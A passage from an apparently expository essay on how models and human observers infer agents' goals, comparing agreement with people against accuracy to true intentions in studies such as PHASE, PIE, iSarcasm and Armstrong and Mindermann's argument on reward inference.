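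Two hundred people judged 100 test videos, with 20 people per video. They chose one of the 36 goals for each agent and said whether the two agents were friendly, neutral or adversarial. On average, they chose the programmed goal 78% of the time (random guessing would give 3%) and the right relation 89% of the time.

SIMPLE is an inverse planner with a physics engine. Each of its hypotheses specifies both agents' goals, their attitudes to each other and their strengths. The model simulates the animation that would follow from each hypothesis, and the further the simulated movements are from the real ones, the less likely the hypothesis. It starts with 15 hypotheses. Over six rounds, it looks for a short stretch where a simulation doesn't match the real animation and uses that stretch to propose a replacement hypothesis.

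SIMPLE's goal probabilities correlated with people's answers at 0.82. The correlations were below 0.6 for the other three models: SocialGNN (a neural network trained on PHASE videos), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (which newer systems have since overtaken), and an inverse planner without physics. SIMPLE was also the most accurate of the four at inferring the actor's true goal, so it ranked first by both standards.

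SIMPLE's weak point was competing scenes, where it identified 59% of goals and people identified 76%. The 95% interval for SIMPLE runs from 41% to 77%, which suggests only about 30 judgments. In one of these scenes, the red and green agents want to take a blue circle to different landmarks, and green steals it from red. SIMPLE recognised red's goal but inferred that green's main goal was to thwart red. It still got the relation right in 91% of competing scenes, because stealing from red and thwarting red are both adversarial. SocialGNN got the relation wrong in every competing scene. Two agents tugging at the same object move together, so a model that relies on patterns of motion mistakes this for cooperation.

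### How closely can a model fit people?

The participants agreed closely with one another. The researchers split them at random into two halves, averaged the answers within each half, and correlated the two sets of averages. Over 1,000 random splits, the mean split-half correlation was 0.92 for goals and 0.96 for relations.

A split-half correlation puts a limit on how well any model can fit the data. Another 20 people would have given slightly different answers, and no model can predict the part of an average that depends on who happened to take part. If averages from two independent groups of the same size correlate at ρ, even a perfect model of the population can be expected to correlate with one group's average at only √ρ. The figure of 0.92 comes from halves with about ten people per video, whereas the models faced the average of all 20, which is steadier. The Spearman–Brown formula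 gives the correlation for groups of twice the size:

ρ₂₀ = 2ρ₁₀ / (1 + ρ₁₀)

That comes to 0.96, so the ceiling is √0.96, or about 0.98. SIMPLE's 0.82 leaves a good deal of human judgment unexplained.

The split-half correlation doesn't depend on the agents' goals. If someone replaced the answer key with random goals, people's accuracy would fall to about 3%, but the correlation would still be 0.92.

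The 0.92 describes averages over about ten people, while the 0.78 describes individuals, so the two numbers don't show that people share wrong interpretations of about a fifth of the agents. In a separate experiment, 186 people watched either PHASE videos or similar videos made by human players, and the most common answer to a PHASE video was the right goal 97% of the time. Most of the individual errors must therefore have been scattered over different wrong goals, so they cancelled out in the group.

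The people in PHASE were so accurate as a group that a model that always gave the true goal a probability of 1 would fit their answers better than SIMPLE does. Suppose that, for every agent, 78% of people choose the true goal and the other 22% all choose the same wrong one. That model would then correlate with their answers at 0.96. The correlation could be as low as 0.77 only if people had been unanimous about every agent and wrong about 22% of them, and in that case the two halves would have matched perfectly. So making SIMPLE more accurate and making it more like people would largely be the same improvement.

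The 97% also affects the comparison between SIMPLE and people. In three of the four kinds of scene, the researchers found no significant difference in goal accuracy between the two. But they scored SIMPLE on its most probable goal and people on their individual answers. SIMPLE's most probable goal is based on all the hypotheses it evaluated, so the most common human answer is arguably a fairer match for it. That answer is right far more often than a typical individual's.

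### Models that share the actors' simulator

SIMPLE had a large advantage over the other models and over people, because it tests each hypothesis with the same kind of simulation that produced the agents' behaviour in PHASE. The paper describes a single simulator, which takes two goals, two attitudes and two strengths and produces an animation. When SIMPLE tests the true hypothesis, it computes what the program that moved the agents would have done.

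The shared details can be specific, such as a setting that controls how strongly an agent avoids travelling when it looks for an object it can't see. At zero, the agent goes to the largest unseen area first. The researchers chose a value that made the agents look natural, and at that value the agent checks nearby areas first. An observer who knew this setting could tell a search from a change of plan more easily than one who had to guess it. SIMPLE also estimates the agents' strengths with a small neural network trained on PHASE's training videos, although the paper says that the model works without training.

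A model's score against true goals can depend heavily on whether the actors share its planner. Suppose, for example, that simulated actors take a certain turn 90% of the time if they want A and 10% of the time if they want B, and that the two goals are equally common. A model with the same planner correctly gives A a probability of 0.9 after the turn, and its average Brier score is 0.18. Now suppose that real people take the turn 60% of the time if they want A and 40% of the time if they want B. The model still gives A a probability of 0.9, and its score rises to 0.66, which is worse than the 0.50 it would get by giving each goal a probability of 0.5. If observers also expect 90% and 10%, the model matches their judgments perfectly in both cases.

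For this reason, the human-made videos would be a good test of SIMPLE. Three people made them, steering the agents in pairs with a keyboard after learning both players' assigned goals. Observers identified these players' goals about as well as the simulated agents' goals, and their most common answer was right 96.5% of the time. For relations, the most common answer was right 92% of the time, compared with 99% for the simulated agents. The paper reports SIMPLE's scores only for the simulated videos.

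Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on Sequential Inverse Plan Search, the method they built around their short-sighted planner. Most of the method's accuracy figures come from paths produced by an optimal planner or by its own model of an actor, with the same settings. They then tested it on paths from five people. Three-quarters of the way along a path in the gem mazes, it gave the true goal the highest probability in 79% of cases for people and 73% for its own simulated actors. On the task of spelling words with blocks, it did worse with people (73%) than with simulated actors (87%).

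The first of these results shows that the mismatch doesn't always lower accuracy. People's goals can be easier to infer than a simulated actor's if people plan better than it does. When the researchers made the simulated actor in the gem mazes quicker to give up planning, the method's accuracy fell from 73% to 53%, partly because such erratic behaviour reveals less about the goal. Five people are too few to show how well the method would work on people in general.

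### Teams that talk

In the study of a human and a robot fetching a gem together, Ying and colleagues also scored their model and people against the team's true goal. The human sometimes begins with a request such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" Sixty participants saw the instructions and another 60 saw only the movements. The model's judgments correlated with people's at 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without. The table gives the average probability that the model and the participants assigned to the true gem.

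| | At the start | Midway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with instructions | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Model, with instructions | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| People, without instructions | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model, without instructions | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

Giving the model the instructions improves both its agreement with people and its inference of the true goal. The correlation was only 0.87 when people had heard the instruction and the model had not. Adding the instruction raised the model's initial probability for the true gem from 0.25 to 0.64.

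In every column, the model gives the true gem more probability than people do, which suggests that it is slightly more accurate. But part of the difference may arise because people ticked every gem that seemed likely, and the probability appears to have been divided equally among the ticked gems. Someone who was 80% sure of blue but also ticked yellow would then count as 50% sure of blue, whereas the model could give blue a probability of 0.8. The Brier scores are much closer. With instructions, the midway scores were 0.09 for the model and 0.10 for people, and without them 0.11 and 0.13.

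The model also had some of SIMPLE's advantage. The researchers made the 20 paths with an automated planner and edited them by hand to make the goals more ambiguous. They also wrote the instructions and gave the model seven examples of similar instructions. They mention that small departures from efficient behaviour, such as the human standing still for a few extra steps, could disrupt the model's inferences. Real people often do that, so the model's small lead over human observers might not hold in a test with real teams.

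Tuning the model's noise to fit people's judgments could also have made it less accurate about the true goal. With a lower noise setting, the model might have given the true gem even more probability on paths mostly produced by a planner, while matching people less closely. The paper shows how agreement with people changes with the noise setting, but gives accuracy only for the chosen setting.

### Do the two standards rank models differently?

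The best candidate for a reversal is in the evaluation of Sequential Inverse Plan Search. The main baseline was a standard inverse planner that allows only for random slips. To make the calculations manageable, the researchers gave this baseline the test paths in advance, so that it could focus on the relevant states. They called it an oracle for that reason, and it couldn't be used in practice.

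For the human comparison, eight people judged ten paths in the gem mazes, and six of those paths included a detour or a failure. The new method correlated with their average judgments at 0.89 and the baseline at 0.51. The gap was smaller on one path where the agent turned back for a key it had passed (0.99 against 0.80).

Accuracy in the same kind of maze is less one-sided. A quarter of the way along a path, the new method ranked the true gem first in 74% of cases, while the baseline did so in 44%. By three-quarters of the way, the new method was still at 74%, but the baseline, which agreed less with people, had reached 80%.

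This is only a partial reversal. The accuracy figures don't come from the ten paths that people judged, and those ten favoured a method designed to handle bad planning. The result also depends on the measure. At the same late point, the new method gave the true gem an average probability of 0.61, compared with 0.42 for the baseline. The baseline gave low probabilities even to the goal it ranked first. On a task with 20 possible cyberattacks as goals, it ranked the right one first every time by the halfway point, but gave it an average probability of 0.24. An assistant that acts on its best guess would do well with the baseline on that task, but one that waits until it is fairly sure would act too late.

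Larger reversals would require scenes in which observers tend to make the same mistake. PHASE contains few such scenes, and in the gem study nearly everyone had found the true goal by the end. Qian, Kryven and colleagues found some in *Modeling human intention inference in continuous 3D domains by inverse planning* (2021). They filmed two people picking up assigned objects from a table of 18, blurred the actors' faces to hide their gaze, and paused the videos partway. Observers guessed which object the actor was reaching for. When the actor stood within reach of everything, observers were almost always right after seeing 80% of the movement. But when a transparent barrier stood across the table, they almost never identified one particular object in the front row.

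Some errors were due to the recordings. The researchers had tracked the actors' wrists but not their fingers for the animated versions, so observers sometimes couldn't identify the object even after seeing the whole reach. In a second experiment, with 30 new observers, the researchers moved the objects to where the wrists had stopped, and accuracy improved. This made the task fairer but changed the scene to suit the movement. A third experiment, with another 30 observers, used fewer objects.

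Their main model, BodyGen, simulates a body with joints that reaches for each object while saving energy and keeping its balance. The alternatives were three simple rules, such as extending the wrist's path in a curve. BodyGen predicted observers' guesses better than the rules did in the early part of reaches over the barrier, though the differences were mostly small. In one example, it identified the right object as soon as the arm began to rise, while the curve rule could not do so until the hand was over the barrier. The researchers fitted all the models to observers' guesses and tested them on further guesses. They gave no overall score against the objects the actors were reaching for.

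Much recent work on language models has the opposite gap. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to build an inverse planner for each question, adding beliefs, goals or earlier events until the answer is certain enough to justify the computation. Across five benchmarks, the system answered 81% of questions correctly, while GPT-4o, the language model it was built on, answered 63% correctly on its own. The first version of the paper does not compare the system's answers with graded human judgments. The project later added tests on classic cognitive experiments, including the one with food trucks, but these use different scenes from the benchmarks.

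The accuracy score does not quite test models against an actor's true goal, because some of the questions are about fictional characters, like Alice and her trophies. A model that matches human judgments well on one task may also not do so on another. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, found that language models can approximate people's judgments in a simple task but fail a logically equivalent one.

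The table below lists the scores. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, except for the gem-fetching team, where it is the probability given to the true gem midway. The figures for Sequential Inverse Plan Search and its baseline are from three-quarters of the way along the path.

| Model | Agreement with observers | Model's accuracy | Observers' accuracy | Who or what produced the behaviour in the accuracy test |
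|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE, all scenes | 0.82 | Highest of four models | 0.78 | A simulator that the model also uses |
| SIMPLE, competing scenes | Not given separately | 0.59 | 0.76 | The same simulator |
| Gem-fetching team, with instructions | 0.965 | 0.65 | 0.56 | A planner, with edits by hand |
| Gem-fetching team, without instructions | 0.925 | 0.55 | 0.44 | The same planner and edits |
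| Sequential Inverse Plan Search, gem mazes | 0.89 | 0.74 | Not given | The model's own planner and an optimal one |
| Its baseline, gem mazes | 0.51 | 0.80 | Not given | The same two planners |
| BodyGen | Best of four models early in reaches over a barrier | Not given | From almost 0 to almost 1, depending on the object and the moment | Two real people |
| AutoToM | Not given | 0.81 | Not given | Benchmark stories and scenes |

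In every row that gives both scores for a model, a program produced most or all of the behaviour. In the study of real people reaching across a table, the researchers could have calculated the missing score without new data, because they already had each model's probabilities and knew which object they had told the actor to pick up.

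## Does it matter whose labels a system learns from?

Many practical systems learn from examples that don't record what the actor was trying to do. A self-driving car or a chatbot learns from thousands of recordings or messages, each labeled with a supposedly correct answer, often by an onlooker. A system trained this way learns to predict the labels onlookers would give. Testing it on more labels from the same onlookers can't show whether it has also learned what the actors intended.

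### Pedestrians who want to cross

*PIE* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues, 2019) is a dataset of more than six hours of dashboard-camera video from Toronto, showing 1,842 pedestrians near the road. *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) still counts it as one of the two most popular datasets for predicting whether pedestrians intend to cross.

Rasouli and colleagues asked viewers, rather than the pedestrians themselves, to judge who wanted to cross, because they considered it infeasible to interview people on the street and watch what they did after the car had passed. They showed viewers about three seconds of video, with an arrow marking one pedestrian, and asked, "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" Viewers answered on a five-point scale. Five people in a laboratory rated every clip, and online workers added ten ratings per clip, for 27,630 ratings in all. To train their own model, the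 researchers averaged the ratings for each pedestrian and rounded the result to yes or no.

The averaged judgments were very consistent. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, averages over five laboratory raters scored 0.97 and averages over ten online workers scored 0.93. Running the Spearman–Brown formula backwards gives about 0.87 for a single laboratory rater and 0.57 for a single online worker, so individual online workers differed a good deal. All four scores measure agreement between raters, so they don't show whether the raters were right about what the pedestrians wanted.

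The closest thing to a check on the viewers' judgments is whether the pedestrians crossed. The viewers judged that 1,410 people wanted to cross and 430 did not. Of the 1,410, only 512 (36%) crossed in front of the car. (York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* page lists slightly different counts.) Only two people crossed when the viewers hadn't expected them to. Rasouli and colleagues take this as a reassuring sign that people are particularly good at interpreting intentions.

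A "no" from the viewers is informative, since 28% of all the pedestrians crossed but almost none of those labelled "no" did. This is much weaker evidence that a "yes" is accurate, because someone who answered "yes" for every pedestrian would have missed no crossings. Nearly half the dataset consists of the 898 people who, according to the viewers, wanted to cross but didn't, and the video can't show how many of them really wanted to.

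Using crossing itself as the label would be worse in some ways. A person at a bus stop may step into the road to see whether the bus is coming. Someone who wants to cross may wait for the car to pass and then cross behind it, out of the camera's view. The driver's behaviour also affects whether people cross, without changing whether they intend to. If the drivers in the videos rarely gave way, a system trained to predict crossing would learn that people waiting at the kerb stay there, and a car that relied on it wouldn't give way either.

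Research on "crossing intention" does not always distinguish the intention to cross from actual crossing. JAAD, the other popular dataset, has no intention labels according to Rasouli and colleagues' comparison, so a system tested on it is presumably predicting whether pedestrians cross.

Their own model matched the viewers' labels 79% of the time, with an F-score of 0.87. The F-score combines precision, the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of the true "yes" cases that it finds. A program that answered "yes" for everyone in the dataset would match 77% of the labels and also have an F-score of 0.87, though the researchers tested on part of the dataset, where the share of "yes" labels may have been different. Adding the model's estimate of intention reduced the error in predicting pedestrians' movements over the next 1.5 seconds by about 4%. This gain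 is small, but it is better evidence for the model because it was measured against what the pedestrians did.

*Can Reasons Help Improve Pedestrian Intent Estimation?* (2024) extends PIE with reasons for each pedestrian's intention, such as giving the car right of way. Five professional annotators supplied them after watching the videos, so the reasons come from onlookers too.

### Sarcasm as meant and as read

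Asking the writer of a text what she meant is easier. For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had already posted. Users also had to explain the sarcasm and restate the sarcastic tweet plainly, and a linguist removed tweets whose explanations made no sense. That left 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 non-sarcastic ones. Three readers then judged each tweet in the test set, and their majority vote became the readers' label.

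| | Readers saw sarcasm | Readers saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Author meant none | 50 | 322 |

Readers missed 30% of the sarcastic tweets, and 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic weren't meant that way. The two sets of labels match on 83% of tweets, but most tweets weren't sarcastic, and calling none of them sarcastic would have matched the authors on 81%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

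κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ, the observed agreement, is 0.83, and pₑ, the agreement expected by chance given how often each side said "sarcastic", is 0.66. Kappa is therefore 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Individual readers agreed less with one another, with kappas between 0.36 and 0.39. Much of their error must therefore have been specific to each reader, and the majority vote probably removed some of it.

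Measured against the authors' labels, the readers' F-score was 0.62. A detector that reproduced the readers' majority perfectly would therefore score 1 against the readers and 0.62 against the authors. The F-score stays the same when the two sets of labels are swapped, so a detector that always identified the author's intended meaning would also score 0.62 against the readers and look mediocre in a test based on their labels.

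Real detectors did far worse. Oprea and Magdy took models that had reached F-scores of up to 0.87 on earlier datasets, and the best of them scored 0.36 on iSarcasm. The two scores aren't directly comparable, so the drop doesn't establish that training on the wrong labels was the cause. The 0.87 comes from a dataset labelled by hashtags such as #sarcasm, which authors add themselves. F-scores also fall when sarcasm is rare. Labelling every text sarcastic scores 0.67 if half the texts are sarcastic, but 0.32 on iSarcasm's test set. The paper also leaves unclear whether the detectors were trained on the older datasets or on iSarcasm's own training tweets.

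A fairer comparison is with tweets that Ellen Riloff and colleagues published in 2013. Readers labeled those tweets, and about 20% were sarcastic, almost the same share as in iSarcasm. The detector that did best on Riloff's tweets scored 0.74 on them but 0.34 on iSarcasm, where calling every tweet sarcastic would score almost as well. The tweets also differed, so the labels may not explain the whole drop.

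*Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (Jang and Frassinelli, 2024) collected sarcasm labels from both the writers and the readers of the same texts. It gave 188 people descriptions of everyday situations, such as getting a watering can as a birthday present when they own no plants. The participants typed what they would say and afterwards rated how sarcastic their own replies were. Four or six other people also rated each set of replies. Writers called 31% of the 7,040 replies sarcastic and readers 34%, but these similar totals don't show that they chose the same replies.

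When Jang and Frassinelli trained language models on the corpus, the models consistently did better with readers' labels than with authors' labels. One likely reason is that the readers had only the situation and the reply, which is also all the models were given, whereas the authors also knew what they had meant. This would make readers' labels easier to predict but no closer to the authors' intentions. A developer who chooses labels only by test score will therefore choose the readers' labels. The same thing can happen on a larger scale when AI systems learn to predict their evaluators.

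Researchers could measure directly how much the choice of labels matters by training two copies of a model on the same replies, one with each set of labels, and testing both copies against both sets. Comparing different corpora can't isolate the effect of the labels. Most of Jang and Frassinelli's models transferred badly from one corpus to another, and they attribute this to differences in setting and style. For example, sarcasm on debate sites tends to attack other people, while sarcasm on Twitter is often self-deprecating.

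Authors' labels are at least practical to collect. *SemEval-2022 Task 6* (Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues, 2022) describes a shared task that 60 teams entered, using English and Arabic texts labelled by the people who wrote them.

### Emotions in social media posts

Labelling emotions raises the same problem as labelling goals, and readers did even worse at it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions each of their posts expressed, or chose "neutral". Six readers labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Five language models from 2023 and 2024 also labelled the posts.

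| Who labelled the posts (majority vote) | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Readers different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. By the same reasoning as with sarcasm, a system that perfectly learned the similar readers' majority labels would have an F-score of only 0.32 against the authors' own labels. Li and colleagues did not train such a system, so the loss in practice could differ.

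The language models were no more precise than the similar readers, but they found more of the emotions that authors had marked. Part of this advantage may come from the majority vote, which drops any emotion that only one of three readers notices. The models generally agreed with one another more than people did, so voting probably dropped fewer of the emotions they found.

Some of the mismatch comes from the long list of emotions, since a reader who chooses "joy" when the author chose "excitement" has made only a small error. Some posts also gave readers few clues. One author introduced a new pet dove and marked the post as expressing love, excitement and optimism. Other authors marked posts as neutral although the wording seemed emotional. The authors may not always be right either, since they were labelling posts up to a year old, and the instructions asked what the post expressed, which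 is not quite the same as what they felt when they wrote it. Because nobody else could check the authors' labels, Li and colleagues kept some that looked spurious.

### What users were looking for

A search engine has even less evidence of a person's goal than a reader of social media posts. For *Still Haven't Found What You're Looking For* (2022), two annotators read search logs and decided whether each series of queries was meant to find information, reach a particular website or do something such as buy a product. They agreed on 66% of the searches. The researchers removed the rest, including those the annotators found ambiguous, to keep label quality high.

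Testing a system only on searches that the annotators agreed on makes the test easier than real use. If the system is right about 90% of those searches and half of the others, its reported accuracy will be 90%, but its accuracy over all the searches will be 76%. Even when the annotators agree, both may be wrong. If a user types the name of a bank, both may assume that she wants the bank's website, when she actually wants news about the bank because she has heard it is in trouble.

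*Why People Search for Images using Web Search Engines* comes closer to the users' own view. In this 2017 study, more than 200 people answered a survey about their image searches, and three annotators grouped the situations they described by purpose. The annotators agreed substantially, but they agreed less when they had only the queries from a search log. The researchers concluded that queries alone don't fully reveal what users want. However, the study compared two kinds of evidence by how much annotators agreed with each other. Studies in which users and annotators label the same searches appear to be rare, so how much is lost by using annotators' labels for search is largely unknown.

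It probably depends on the label. *Analyzing and Characterizing User Intent in Information-seeking Conversations* (2018) had online workers sort messages into 12 kinds, including follow-up questions, further details and thanks. These mostly describe what a message does in the conversation, which a stranger can usually tell from the text. For example, a stranger can recognise a follow-up question about train times without knowing that the person asking wants to get home before her children do.

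### When human judgments belong in a benchmark

In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that AI benchmarks rely too little on human judgments, and point out that many tests of supposedly human-like AI contain no human data. They took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks and asked 117 people to rate the possible answers from 0 to 100.

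On average, people's answers agreed with the official labels 70% of the time. On a task that asked whether remarks were supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. One remark was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." Its benchmark label is "unsupportive", but people gave it an average of 69, where 100 means definitely supportive. The paper calls these percentages human accuracy, but for a question like this it is hard to say what would make the label right and the people wrong.

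Ying and colleagues recommend that such benchmarks take their labels from people and keep the full spread of answers, both across the population and within each person. Many of their participants gave middling ratings but, when asked separately, said they were highly confident in them. So a rating of 60 can mean that the person finds a remark mildly supportive, rather than that they are unsure. Reducing ratings to yes or no, or taking a majority vote, discards that information.

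The spread of people's answers can be useful even when there is a true answer. Ying and colleagues cite work by Joshua Peterson and colleagues in which image classifiers did better on unfamiliar pictures after training on the full range of people's answers instead of the majority's choice. Training on how viewers divided over each scene might similarly improve a model of pedestrians. But the share of onlookers who infer a goal isn't necessarily the probability that the actor has it. In iSarcasm, only 55% of the tweets that a majority of readers called sarcastic were meant to be.

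Ying and colleagues limit their argument to benchmarks that test whether a system judges as people do. They say the argument is strongest for questions with no independent standard of correctness, such as whether an act is morally permissible or a joke is funny. They also think human-like systems are useful as simulated people and as partners whose behaviour users can predict. They accept that copying human errors may be counterproductive for proving theorems or predicting protein structures.

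Their nine benchmarks differ on this point. One is about whether a text is meant to be ironic, and another is about whether it is intended as dark humour. People agreed with the official labels 73% of the time on both. Readers' answers are the right standard if a company wants to know how its customers will take a joke. But if the question is what the writer meant, the benchmark needs the writer's answer, because adding more readers would only give a more precise picture of how the text comes across.

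## Can behaviour alone reveal the true goal?

A writer can say whether she meant to be sarcastic, but a system that infers goals often has no such labels and can learn only from what people do. Even if we knew what a person would do in every situation she could face, more than one account of her goals might fit.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this is wrong. They describe an actor as a pair, (p, R). The reward function, R, assigns a number to each action in each situation, which is higher the more she wants to take that action. The planner, p, includes all her skill and biases, and turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what she will do in each situation. A pair is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is her policy. They assume that the observer already knows π perfectly,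 to set aside any problem of missing data.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. Inverse planning can infer a goal only because it assumes a planner in advance, such as the noisily rational one with parameter β.

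### Five accounts of a left turn

Suppose a woman comes to the same corner every day, where the station is to the left and the market is to the right. She turns left on both working days and Saturdays. The sensible explanation is that she wants to catch a train on working days and go to the market on Saturdays, but on Saturdays she turns the wrong way out of habit. At least four other explanations fit her behaviour equally well.

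| Account | Rewards on working days | Rewards on Saturdays | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | left 1, right 0 | left 0, right 1 | Takes the better turn on working days, and turns left on Saturdays from habit |
| Indifferent | left 0, right 0 | left 0, right 0 | Turns left whatever the rewards are |
| Greedy | left 1, right 0 | left 1, right 0 | Takes the turn with the higher reward |
| Anti-greedy | left −1, right 0 | left −1, right 0 | Takes the turn with the lower reward |
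| Sensible, reversed | left −1, right 0 | left 0, right −1 | Takes the worse turn on working days, and turns left on Saturdays from habit |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy planner-reward pairs degenerate. In the indifferent pair, the actor wants nothing. In the greedy pair, she wants to do exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake. In the anti-greedy pair, she always does what she likes least. The last row negates both the planner and the rewards of the sensible account, and the two negations cancel, leaving the behaviour unchanged.

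All five accounts predict the same turns, but they would lead an assistant to act very differently. On the sensible account, it should remind her about the market on Saturdays. On the reversed account, it should make her miss her train on working days and keep her away from the market at weekends. Watching her for longer won't help tell the accounts apart. If she stops on Saturdays after fifty metres, sighs and turns back, the greedy account still fits because it gives those actions a reward of 1.

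An assistant that knows nothing about the reward function has no safe choice. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017) that, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function for which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible choice could lose. Suppose the assistant picks a turn for the woman, and one turn is worth 1 to her and the other −1. The wrong turn leaves her 2 worse off than the right one, and tossing a coin still leaves her 1 worse off on average.

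Opposite goals can produce the same action in ordinary situations too. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want him to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and be relying on his confidence, which suggests that he has the better hand. We could normally find out by watching her play when she knew Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting her play would again require many assumptions about people. Knowing the procedure in her head would also help, if we could tell which part represented the cards and which represented Bob.

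### Simplicity is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that scientists' usual preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out the degenerate accounts, even though these look contrived. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

In any compatible pair, running the planner on the reward function produces the woman's behaviour, π, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The degenerate pairs are only slightly longer than that program, because each adds about a line of code, either "ignore the rewards and do π" or "give 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, then choose the highest reward". They are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit. The reversed pair is about as simple as the sensible one because it adds only two minus signs.

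This part of the argument is a proof, but it holds only for reasonable languages, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, never lengthen a description by more than a small constant, c. They call these results semi-formal because how small c has to be is a matter of intuition, and what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

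The remaining step is their conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. One reason is that it has to describe people's errors in great detail. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something, and a full account would have to include why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another reason is that people disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even with their own earlier opinions, so any account involves many choices that the behaviour doesn't determine. Finally, philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for a very long time without finding one.

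Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture may be true, but they haven't shown it. Their reasons show only that the sensible pair is complex, and the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour. If people have goals and a planner in their heads, the shortest program might work by running that pair. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, since each of them needs π. The same kind of argument would also seem to show that physicists can't use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the universe's starting state, because a law that everything happens as it does would fit every observation.

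The reversed pair is harder to dismiss, because the argument about it doesn't rely on the conjecture. A prior based on program length usually halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so even two minus signs would affect the result. But whether they count for or against the sensible pair may depend on an arbitrary feature of the programming language, which is no basis for deciding whether a woman loves or hates the market. For example, the language might have a built-in command for finding the largest number but not the smallest, or the reverse.

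### How people interpret one another

People nevertheless routinely judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. These "normative assumptions", as they call them, favour one pair of goal and planning method over another when both predict the same behaviour. One example is the assumption that people are roughly rational. Another is Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' assumption that actors plan only a short way ahead.

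An online essay, *Normative assumptions*, shows how fine-grained these assumptions can be. It describes a customer who offers more for a product after hearing a high random number, after the seller compliments her, or after he compliments her while the exchange is being broadcast to the world. Her behaviour changes in the same way each time. The essay classifies the effect of the random number as a bias, the response to the public compliment as perfectly rational, and the response to the private one as somewhere in between. Most people would probably agree, but they would be applying a theory about what matters to human beings, which the size of her offers does not reveal.

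Armstrong has proposed using such judgments to find out what people want. His argument can be laid out in five steps:

1. People use much the same mental machinery to interpret one another, and to interpret themselves.
2. Their judgments therefore tend to agree. Almost everyone thinks that a man who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is angry, and the man himself would usually say so too.
3. Behaviour alone can't produce these judgments, so the machinery must be supplying normative assumptions.
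4. One person's view of another's preferences and rationality is informative about that other person's preferences and rationality.
5. A system can therefore learn how people interpret one another, and use this to choose among the compatible pairs.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the first three. It is a normative assumption, and it applies only to humans judging humans. If engineers built a machine that truly valued paying prices close to random numbers, people would mistake its preference for a bias.

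The argument's weak point is that shared machinery also produces shared errors. The observers on the balcony agreed that the woman was heading for A because they all made the same assumption about the gap in the wall. The second step would still hold if the machinery were badly wrong, so agreement can't establish the fourth. The machinery may also differ between people, as it seems to when non-autistic adults in Britain misread movements made by autistic people.

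Calling observers "informative" doesn't specify how reliable they are. Suppose they say that an actor wants A in 80% of the cases where she does, and in 60% of the cases where she doesn't. Their judgment that she wants A then raises its probability from 50% to only 57%. If the rates were 95% and 5%, it would raise the probability to 95%. The observers are informative in both cases, but a system needs to distinguish between them. It can't do this from behaviour alone, because measuring observers' reliability requires some actors whose goals are already known.

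What the actor says may be better evidence of her goal, but it also has to be interpreted. If the woman says "I've done it again" when she reaches the station on a Saturday, her regret indicates both what she wanted and that she went wrong, and no observer has to guess. But whether people express regret depends on who is listening. Someone may praise a present in front of the aunt who gave it while wishing she had got something else. Training a system to detect insincerity from examples that people have labelled doesn't solve this because, as *Normative assumptions* points out, the labels are also human statements, and someone would have to decide whether to trust them. The woman's regret is even consistent with the reversed account, if we assume she was trying to tell us that she hates the market and failed at that too.

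Trusting regret is therefore a normative assumption, and so is trusting what people say about themselves. The best reply to the objections is that every method of inferring a goal from behaviour relies on some assumption of this kind, so Armstrong's proposal is not unusual in relying on one that behaviour can't prove. The objections still matter for choosing between assumptions. A system could use several, for example by giving the actor's regret more weight when she is alone and observers' judgments more weight when she has a reason to pretend.

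### Prediction without understanding

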